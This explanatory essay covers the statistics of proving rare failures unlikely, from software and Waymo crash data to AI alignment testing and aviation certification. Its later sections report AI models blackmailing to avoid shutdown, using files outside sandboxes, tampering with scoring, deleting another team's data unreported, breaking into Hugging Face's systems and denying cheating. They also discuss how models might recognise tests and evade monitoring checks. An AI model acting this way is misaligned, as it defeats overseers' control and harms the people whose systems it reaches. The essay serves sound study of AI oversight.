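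Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a program can be expected to keep running without a failure when nothing is known about it except how long it has already done so. After *t* hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without a failure must already have observed it do so for a billion hours.

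Combining several programs shifts the problem to showing that they fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failure were instead one in 100,000 hours, a year-long test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who took that result as evidence of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that programs do not fail independently, but can never confirm independence at the level required for critical systems.

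### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. They may have proved some of its properties, kept it very simple or built similar programs before. Littlewood and Strigini considered all three and found that each helps less than one might hope.

Suppose a company has used the same method for ten earlier products, and all ten met their targets. Starting from no prior knowledge, the chance that the next product will also succeed after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11/12 in this case. That leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target, which is far too high for a product that may kill people. The calculation is also valid only if the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure resemblance.

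A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can support a much stronger claim than testing can. If engineers have good grounds to be 99.9% sure that a program contains no faults, they can put the chance that it will ever fail at no more than 0.1%, without billions of hours of testing. But the proof may contain a mistake, or the specification may be wrong, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to justify 99.9% confidence rather than 99%.

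A record of many units in service is the most direct evidence about rare failures. A million identical thermostats accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But this evidence comes only after customers have taken the risk, and four months of running will not reveal a fault that takes a year to appear. AT&T's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

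The most practical approach is to design the whole system so that no complex program needs to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate backup systems. About 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure are enough to support that figure. Yet requirements have sometimes become stricter. By 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

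Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how much a system's design can lower the accuracy it needs from an AI component. The example is a device that warns pilots if they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. The device may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi runs, a fairly lenient limit because the pilots are also looking for signs. A neural network examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches, and the device recognises a sign if the network finds it in at least six. A network that misses the sign in 10% of images is good enough if its misses are independent, because it will then miss the sign in seven or more of the 12 images only about once in 20,000 runs.

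But 12 pictures of one sign, taken in quick succession, are not independent. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, the device will miss signs five times as often as its limit allows, while the network's average miss rate barely changes. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, and therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to check whether the finished device meets them. By the rule of three, checking the device directly would take about 15,000 taxi runs without a missed sign, which is expensive but feasible.

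Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in every case. This seems compatible with the view of Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote in 2011 that they had never meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because it depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They added that cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the simulated conditions and the grading of results could be trusted.

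### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

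The test is also hard to pass for a car that is safer than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. A car with half their death rate would cause 1.5 on average and would have a 22% chance of causing none. If it caused one death, the company would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling rides to the public.

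Waymo has since driven almost that far, mostly with paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below are calculated from its percentages.

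| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury after one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Air bag inflated in a head-on crash | 13 | 9 | Could be chance |

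These numbers settle the question for injuries on ordinary streets in those areas. If the cars had more than a fifth of the human rate of serious crashes, a count as low as three would be very unlikely. The figures are Waymo's own, but they are based on crash reports that the company must file with federal regulators, and outside researchers can check them. They include crashes regardless of fault, which may explain why the improvement is smallest for crashes where the car is hit from behind, which even a careful driver can do little to avoid.

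The comparison doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. A car that prevents 95% of serious crashes very likely prevents many deaths too, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

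The human figures also exclude motorways, and analysts have pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. Crash statistics leave out other harms, such as the delay Waymo's cars caused to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

Driving more cars at once provides more evidence about failures in individual cars, but not about a single failure that affects the whole fleet, such as a cyberattack or a bad software update. If a company runs a fleet for five years without such a failure, it can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is below about 0.6 a year.

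### Forecasting failures from near misses

AI companies typically test a chatbot with hundreds or thousands of queries before it goes on to answer billions a day. A thousand safe answers put the failure rate below 0.3%, which could still mean almost three million failures in every billion queries.

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer. Because a chatbot's output is partly random, a query that gets a refusal in one test may still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The researchers estimate this probability either by repeating the query many times or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's word probabilities.

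Researchers then look at how the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1% chance, the worst of 100,000 a 10% chance, and the worst of a million about a 32% chance. A developer who never saw a harmful answer in testing could then expect some queries to produce one regularly after release.

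Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this kind of pattern. Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to only the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information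 as a success, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is to assume that a failure nobody has seen will never happen, but it is too rough to show that a system meets a strict limit. Small risks can also add up across many queries, even if no single query stands out. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

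The researchers forecast failures for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for distribution shift or for attackers who learn from failed attempts.

### Estimating the risk without finding a failure

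Some failures may be so rare that testers can't find even a near miss. For example, a model that behaved well whenever its input looked like a test might pass billions of tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such a failure from the model's structure, without finding an input that causes it.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers describe all the likely inputs at once as a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a certain average and spread. They then calculate roughly what this distribution becomes after each layer. The last layers belong to a second network, a "catastrophe detector", which outputs 1 if the model's proposed action would cause a disaster and 0 if not. Their estimate of how likely the model is to propose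 such an action is the probability of a 1 in the final distribution.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when 20 features of an action are all present, and each is present one time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of all 20 is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any amount of testing to measure. But this calculation, like multiplying the failure rates of ten safeguards, relies on independence. If a single cause makes all 20 features present in one input in a billion, the true probability is at least 10³¹ times the estimate.

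The method has other weaknesses. A bell curve rarely stays a bell curve after passing through a layer, so the researchers have to replace the result with the closest bell curve at each step. The curve that fits best overall can fit very badly for the rare inputs that matter. The researchers also don't yet know how to build a catastrophe detector that catches most disasters without making the model useless.

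The new methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in the experiments. In this older technique, testers try the most failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correct for the difference. For example, if one trip in 100 is in cold rain, a tester can do half the test drives in cold rain and count each failure there as a fiftieth of a failure. This saves a lot of driving, but only if the tester already knows that cold rain is dangerous.

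The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate doesn't have to be precise to be useful. A model that is only pretending to be safe should be much more likely to cause a disaster deliberately than another model is to cause one by accident, so even a crude estimate could tell them apart. This is a good reason to pursue the research, but no developer can yet rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

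### What a clean record takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because people use it for different things. Suppose the pharmacy's software gets one ordinary label in 1,000 wrong, and one in ten of those with unusual dosing schedules. The same software would then have an error rate of about 0.2% at a high-street branch where 1% of labels are unusual, and about 3% at a hospital branch where 30% are. The branches may also disagree about what counts as an error, since a clumsy but accurate sentence might be fine for a nurse but confusing for a patient.

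Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in a particular user's work. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which should concentrate on difficult cases, from testing that estimates reliability, which should sample cases as often as they occur in use. Most benchmarks designed to challenge models are closer to the first kind. A model that fails 30% of a difficult benchmark may rarely fail at a customer's routine work, while passing an easy benchmark doesn't rule out frequent failures at unusual work. Zhao proposes a research programme to connect test results to particular users, but has not yet tested the whole approach.

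The trials also have to be independent. If the pharmacy's 3,000 test labels consist of 100 prescriptions, each repeated 30 times with different patients' names, and the software treats a given prescription the same way every time, the test amounts to 100 trials. The limit on the error rate is then 3% instead of 0.1%, and lowering it would require testing more prescriptions.

A third assumption is that the system stays the same. Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals after the power cut, so its record covers more than one version of the software. Applying old evidence to a new version is reasonable if the change is small and well understood, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. A company that updates its model every month and checks 10,000 uses between updates cannot show that the failure rate is below three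 in 10,000 from tests of the current version alone.

Finally, someone has to grade the results correctly, which becomes harder as failures become rarer. If a grader wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 answers, a million tests will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and a real failure that happens once in a million will be hard to find among them. Missed failures are more dangerous. If a grader notices only half of the mistakes, whatever their kind, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, extra tests don't help. A checker who uses the same faulty dictionary as the label software will approve its wrong translations every time, and even after approving three billion of them won't know how often they occur.

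## AI alignment methods that usually work

AI alignment means making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers do it mostly through training, for instance by rewarding a model for answers that people or other AI models judge to be helpful, honest and harmless.

These methods usually work, and they are getting better. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, describes how the company audits its models. One AI model puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third model grades the response. Several leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic then added fairly simple training data aimed at such behaviour, and the rate of that behaviour fell to almost zero in the models it released from September 2025.

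An alignment method that usually works is a major advance for a chatbot that drafts emails. But when an AI system runs a company's computers or helps build its own successor, the method's value depends on what happens when it fails.

### Confusion and the wrong goal

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. In a malign failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. A benign failure can still do terrible harm, as when an AI agent erases a hospital's records because it mistakes them for test data.

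Suppose an agent buys supplies for a factory and gets the price wrong by $100 on 100 of its 10,000 orders. If the agent is confused, it will overpay about as often as it underpays, so the net gain or loss will usually be under about $2,000. If it has learned to favour one supplier, it will overpay every time and the factory will lose $10,000. It will also tend to make errors where they help that supplier most, so they will probably be larger than $100 each.

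Ordinary incompetence can be hard to separate from skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. A small mistake in the prediction is ordinary incompetence, but the search then leads the system to skillfully pursue something the person doesn't want.

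Christiano doubts that developers can eliminate all benign failures, but has some hope of eliminating malign ones. Training strengthens the parts of a network that improve performance on its training tasks. A part that did nothing during training could not have become competent, so a malign failure must draw on abilities the model was already using. Researchers who could interpret the network might therefore find the problem while it behaves normally, without guessing which situation would trigger the failure. For now, they can interpret only fragments of what happens inside a large model.

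### When average behaviour is enough

Christiano also separates high-stakes settings from low-stakes ones, where average behaviour matters most, as with air bags. Developers don't have to anticipate every unusual situation in a low-stakes setting. If conditions change, the system performs badly until they retrain it on the new cases, and the total harm stays small.

The formal version uses three quantities. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to grow no faster than

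*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

If one decision can cost at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the limit on total losses after *T* decisions is $1,000 × √*T*, ignoring a constant factor. After 10,000 decisions the limit is $100,000, or $10 a decision. After 100 million it is $10 million, or ten cents a decision. Mathematicians have proved such limits for simpler forms of machine learning but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

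The limit is useless if *ρ* is large enough. If a single decision could destroy the company, the formula would permit losses many times the company's total assets, and nobody would be left to do the retraining. Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people.

Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome. If people can't tell good decisions from bad ones, they will retrain the system to make more of the bad ones. Things could then get worse in thousands of small steps, each of which looks harmless.

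In a high-stakes setting, one decision can be irreversible, so developers have to find the dangerous cases beforehand. They can train a second AI system to search for them, but each new failure may take much longer to find than the last. Christiano imagines that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years. A model with millions of users will also encounter far more situations than its testers can try.

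Most failures that users now report are recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which an AI model sorted by severity. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, and 17% damage that was costly to fix. The other 3.4%, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. Like the Air Force's early accident data, they have no denominator, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. They also leave out any failures that users didn't notice.

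### When to assume the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris points out that they do this for several reasons, and that each calls for a different answer when someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | When it applies | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
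| Somebody or something is looking for the worst case | An attacker or a hostile AI system chooses what happens | Such actions are rare, but something is selecting for them |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | A process picks more or less at random among them | The outcome isn't unusual, so let's discuss how common it is |
| Researchers want a general solution | They don't yet know the conditions of use | Perhaps, but a method that works in the hard case also works in easier ones |
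| Work has more effect in the worse cases | The researcher thinks disaster is less likely than not | Yes, but that is where extra effort changes most |
| Success requires many things to go right | There is a long list of unlikely problems | Each one is unlikely, but someone should still remove them |

Only the first two are reasons to expect a bad outcome. Cryptographers designing a way to send secret messages assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this seldom happens. They assume this because it gives them a method that works whoever is listening.

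Shlegeris admits he confused the first two reasons. A hostile AI system would look for gaps in the checks on its behaviour, so closing nine out of ten might achieve almost nothing. But the training process isn't hostile. If it produces a dangerous model once in 100 attempts, a method that reduces this to once in 200 halves the risk. Success rates are therefore useful for judging training methods, but much less useful for judging barriers around a model that is trying to get out.

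The risks from many unlikely problems add up, just as rare failures do over repeated use. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as alignment research advances, and that the curve is steepest where success and disaster are equally likely. A small advance there improves the chance of success about 25 times as much as it would if the probability of disaster were 1% or 99%. By this reasoning, people who think disaster is very likely should work on the more hopeful scenarios.

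### How far the failure rates have fallen

Anthropic tests whether its models respect the limits of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, by weakening the sandbox and watching what they do. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. It was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

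In the tests, Mythos 5.2 crossed the line about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, Mythos 5 would have a 63% chance of crossing the line at least once in two scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 would need 22 scenarios to reach a 50% chance. Over 100 scenarios, however, the chance for Mythos 5.2 would rise to 96%. How much this matters depends on how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses and on what is outside them.

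However, in September 2026, between these two models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment from "very low" to "low", because its models' behaviour in some recent cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. In November, the company also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low.

The security company Gray Swan compares models from different developers. For one benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, AI agents do ordinary tasks in which they have an opportunity to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and doing something the agent has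 no permission to do. In December 2026 the results included these:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

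These rates are averages over the 25 scenarios, so they can hide a concentrated weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would find the agent useless, while most other companies would never see it cheat.

The rates also count all cheating equally. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and didn't report it. An agent that only inflated its own score would count the same. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a far more serious case from July 2026, outside Gray Swan's tests. A group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the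 answers to a cybersecurity test. This was a malign failure by Christiano's definition, because the agents were highly competent and nobody had wanted them to do it.

People who accept all these figures still disagree about how reassuring they are. They disagree about whether anyone would notice a serious failure, whether models behave in use as they do in tests, and whether the damage could be undone.

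### Would anyone notice?

A measured failure rate includes only the failures that somebody finds. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and individually audited all 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions on the web, and others had read the answers from the test's own files. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one that reported it in 3.4% of successful attempts.

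Telling the models not to cheat helped. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the instructions made four models cheat more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. An auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

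Asking a model whether it cheated is not a dependable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

MIRI's reliability engineer worries that training a model to pass tests may only teach it to hide its failures. Dreadnode's results are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it, because the company changed the models' instructions, not their training.

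Sam Bowman accepts the danger but thinks developers can manage it. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman compares alignment to bowling with barriers that keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutters. Developers would train a model as well as they could, then examine it in several largely independent ways, such as reading its internal activity and tempting it to misbehave. If any check gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

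Bowman concedes that no single check is reliable enough, but argues that half a dozen good ones would be very hard to evade. To evade them, a model would have to plan harm without revealing it in its written reasoning or in any internal signal researchers can read, and tell real opportunities from many fake ones. This would be difficult for a model about as capable as a human expert. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and adjusted the training, which partly solved the problem.

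Bowman acknowledges a weakness in the plan. Each time developers reject a model and try again, they may be selecting for a dangerous one that gets past the checks. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose one training run in ten produces a dangerous model, and the checks catch 90% of those and never reject a good one. In 1,000 runs, 900 good models and ten dangerous ones will pass, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If nine runs in ten produce a dangerous model, 100 good ones and 90 dangerous ones will pass, and the chance rises to about 47%.

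Repeated warnings are therefore a bad sign in themselves. If the runs are independent, five rejections in a row would happen about six times in a million under the first assumption, but 35% of the time under the second. Adjusting the training after each warning can also weaken the checks. If the share of dangerous models they catch fell from 90% to 50%, the 1% chance would rise to about 5%. Bowman thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks might repeat the process thousands of times safely, but those with only two or three could be unlucky after a handful of repeats.

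Independence matters as much for alignment methods as it does for pressure sensors, and Dung and Mai's comparison of safety techniques suggests that several popular ones share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly combines four arguments to conclude that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Each argument alone shows only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger, provided that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. But if a series of models could recognise tests, the company might misjudge both its newest model and its experience with earlier ones.

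### Tests that a model may recognise

Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also looked for signs of this suspicion in the model's internal activity. It found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company revealed almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

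Estimates of a model's failure rate could depend heavily on how it would have behaved if it hadn't recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of 1,000 audits, and that in 430 of the others it behaves well after recognising the test. If it would have behaved equally well without recognising the test, the failure rate is 1%. If those 430 audits provide no evidence and the remaining 570 are typical, the rate is 1.8%. If the model would have misbehaved in all 430, the rate is 44%. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, for instance by taking more risks because it thought nothing was real.

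Leike had some evidence that the effect was small in an earlier model. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model more likely to recognise tests. The finished model recognised tests much less often and misbehaved much less. If it had been behaving well only for the testers, it should have misbehaved more. This is encouraging, but it concerns a model from 2025, and Leike makes no claim about other companies' models.

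Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than whether a model recognises tests. He calls a situation dangerous if an AI system in it could really escape human control. Developers want to know that the system would refuse the opportunity, but they can't test this directly without taking the risk. They have to train and test it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

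People sometimes manage without a full test beforehand. Carlsmith is confident that a good friend would not commit murder given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and the first moon landing succeeded without a full rehearsal. An AI system also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it meets, not in every imaginable one.

Several things make the problem harder with AI. Even in a safe test, people may be unable to judge a long series of complex actions. They may also fail to train good behaviour even when they can recognise it, as the persistence of jailbreaks shows. They can't test how a system would behave in a world where someone had already cured cancer. The system may be working against them, and they can't easily see how it makes decisions. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable, because an expert hacker can do damage from places where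 a clumsy one can't.

Researchers can study AI systems far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. They can run a model through millions of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each stage of training alters its behaviour. Carlsmith expects developers will soon have tested AI systems much more extensively than anyone tests the people society trusts most. Whether that is enough depends on whether the systems are honest in the tests, so Carlsmith treats detecting faked good behaviour as a separate step that has to come first.

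### Writing down what the system should do

Some people think ordinary engineering practice would solve most of these problems. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, and called rejecting them one of the "dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam proposed specifications, hundreds of pages long, stating how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

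Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that engineers can write such a document only if they know what the product is for. At Byrnes's old firm, a sensor had to deliver a certain measurement every so many milliseconds, within stated limits of error. An AI system that could found and run a company would be valuable because nobody could tell it what to do. A specification written when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994 could not have covered its cloud computing business, which nobody had yet imagined.

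Byrnes thinks that specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law, also fails. A clever system that obeys the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If the system instead obeyed their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it would obey that rule.

This argument applies to very capable, independent systems. A pharmacy could write a good specification for its label software. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that companies already write long specifications for today's chatbots, covering topics like medical advice and biological weapons, and that much of their safety work consists of extending them. Another reader suggested Leveson's approach, in which engineers identify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible, without prescribing everything the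 system does.

Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes considers deep understanding, careful testing and attention to near misses the bare minimum for getting a new kind of system right the first time. They disagree about whether these practices can work before someone discovers how to describe and predict an AI system's motives, as engineers can predict how a bridge will vibrate.

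### Will there be a second chance?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because current methods seemed likely to be good enough, thinks alignment has turned out easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Garriga-Alonso reasons that AI progress has been smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. Leike likewise expects the step from today's models to automated alignment researchers to be gradual, which would let developers improve their safeguards along with the models.

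Byrnes argues that however slowly AI progresses, there will be a first time that AI systems could permanently seize power, and that it will differ from every earlier test. Byrnes compares this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

The comparison is fair if the only result of each test is that the atmosphere did not ignite. But physicists could also measure temperatures in the smaller explosions, and if these matched their calculations, they would have good reason to trust the calculations for the larger bomb. Gradual progress helps in the same way if developers can measure something that changes before a disaster, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and understand why it changes. Researchers have begun to make forecasts from such measurements and to estimate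 very small risks from a model's structure, but neither method is accurate enough to rely on when a failure would be irreversible.

Carlsmith's position is between these. Developers must succeed on the first try at each large increase in AI ability, with no chance to correct a disaster. But each success is evidence that their methods work, and gives them a trustworthy system that can help with the next one.

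Leike writes that aligning current models is alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike regards aligning systems far more capable than people as an unsolved problem, but argues that humans don't have to solve it themselves. They need only build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, and they can check its work because it is in their own field. Bowman's plan has a similar limit, because models much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways round the checks that no human tester would think of.

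A reader of Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all misjudge the same result, including the copies that review the work. A model makes these judgements throughout a project, from how it structures its code to which patterns it reports, so people can't easily pick out the doubtful parts to check.

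*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to offset the greater harm they could do.

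## Rules for deciding whether a technique may be used

For decades, regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and medicines have had to decide whether people may use things that sometimes fail. All of their rules depend on something besides the success rate, usually how bad a failure would be and sometimes what people would use instead.

### How aviation limits failures

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, divides the possible effects into five classes:

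| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers are inconvenienced | No limit |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, and there may be injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

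A failure that happens once in a million hours is acceptable if it only makes the crew's work harder, but not if it kills someone.

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that aircraft of the time had a severe accident about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They therefore allowed Concorde one accident from such faults in 10 million hours. Checking every possible failure against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion flight hours.

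The FAA can reject a design that meets the probability limit on paper if experience suggests that the failure could really happen. A failure condition exactly at the limit has a 33% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet that flies 400 million hours over its lifetime.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a bolt will break once in 100 billion hours. That is 100 times better than the limit, but if the break would crash the aircraft, the manufacturer normally has to change the design. The rule guards against mistakes in the calculation, since nobody can test a bolt for 100 billion hours. The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, so two sensors that share a power supply may not satisfy the rule.

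Previously, an aircraft could enter service with an undetected failure that would cause a disaster if combined with one more. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a change to the regulations, now requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations.

The numerical limits do not apply to software. Pai explains that aviation guidelines require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more severe, and deliberately avoid using failure probabilities for software. For machine-learning components, Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical target.

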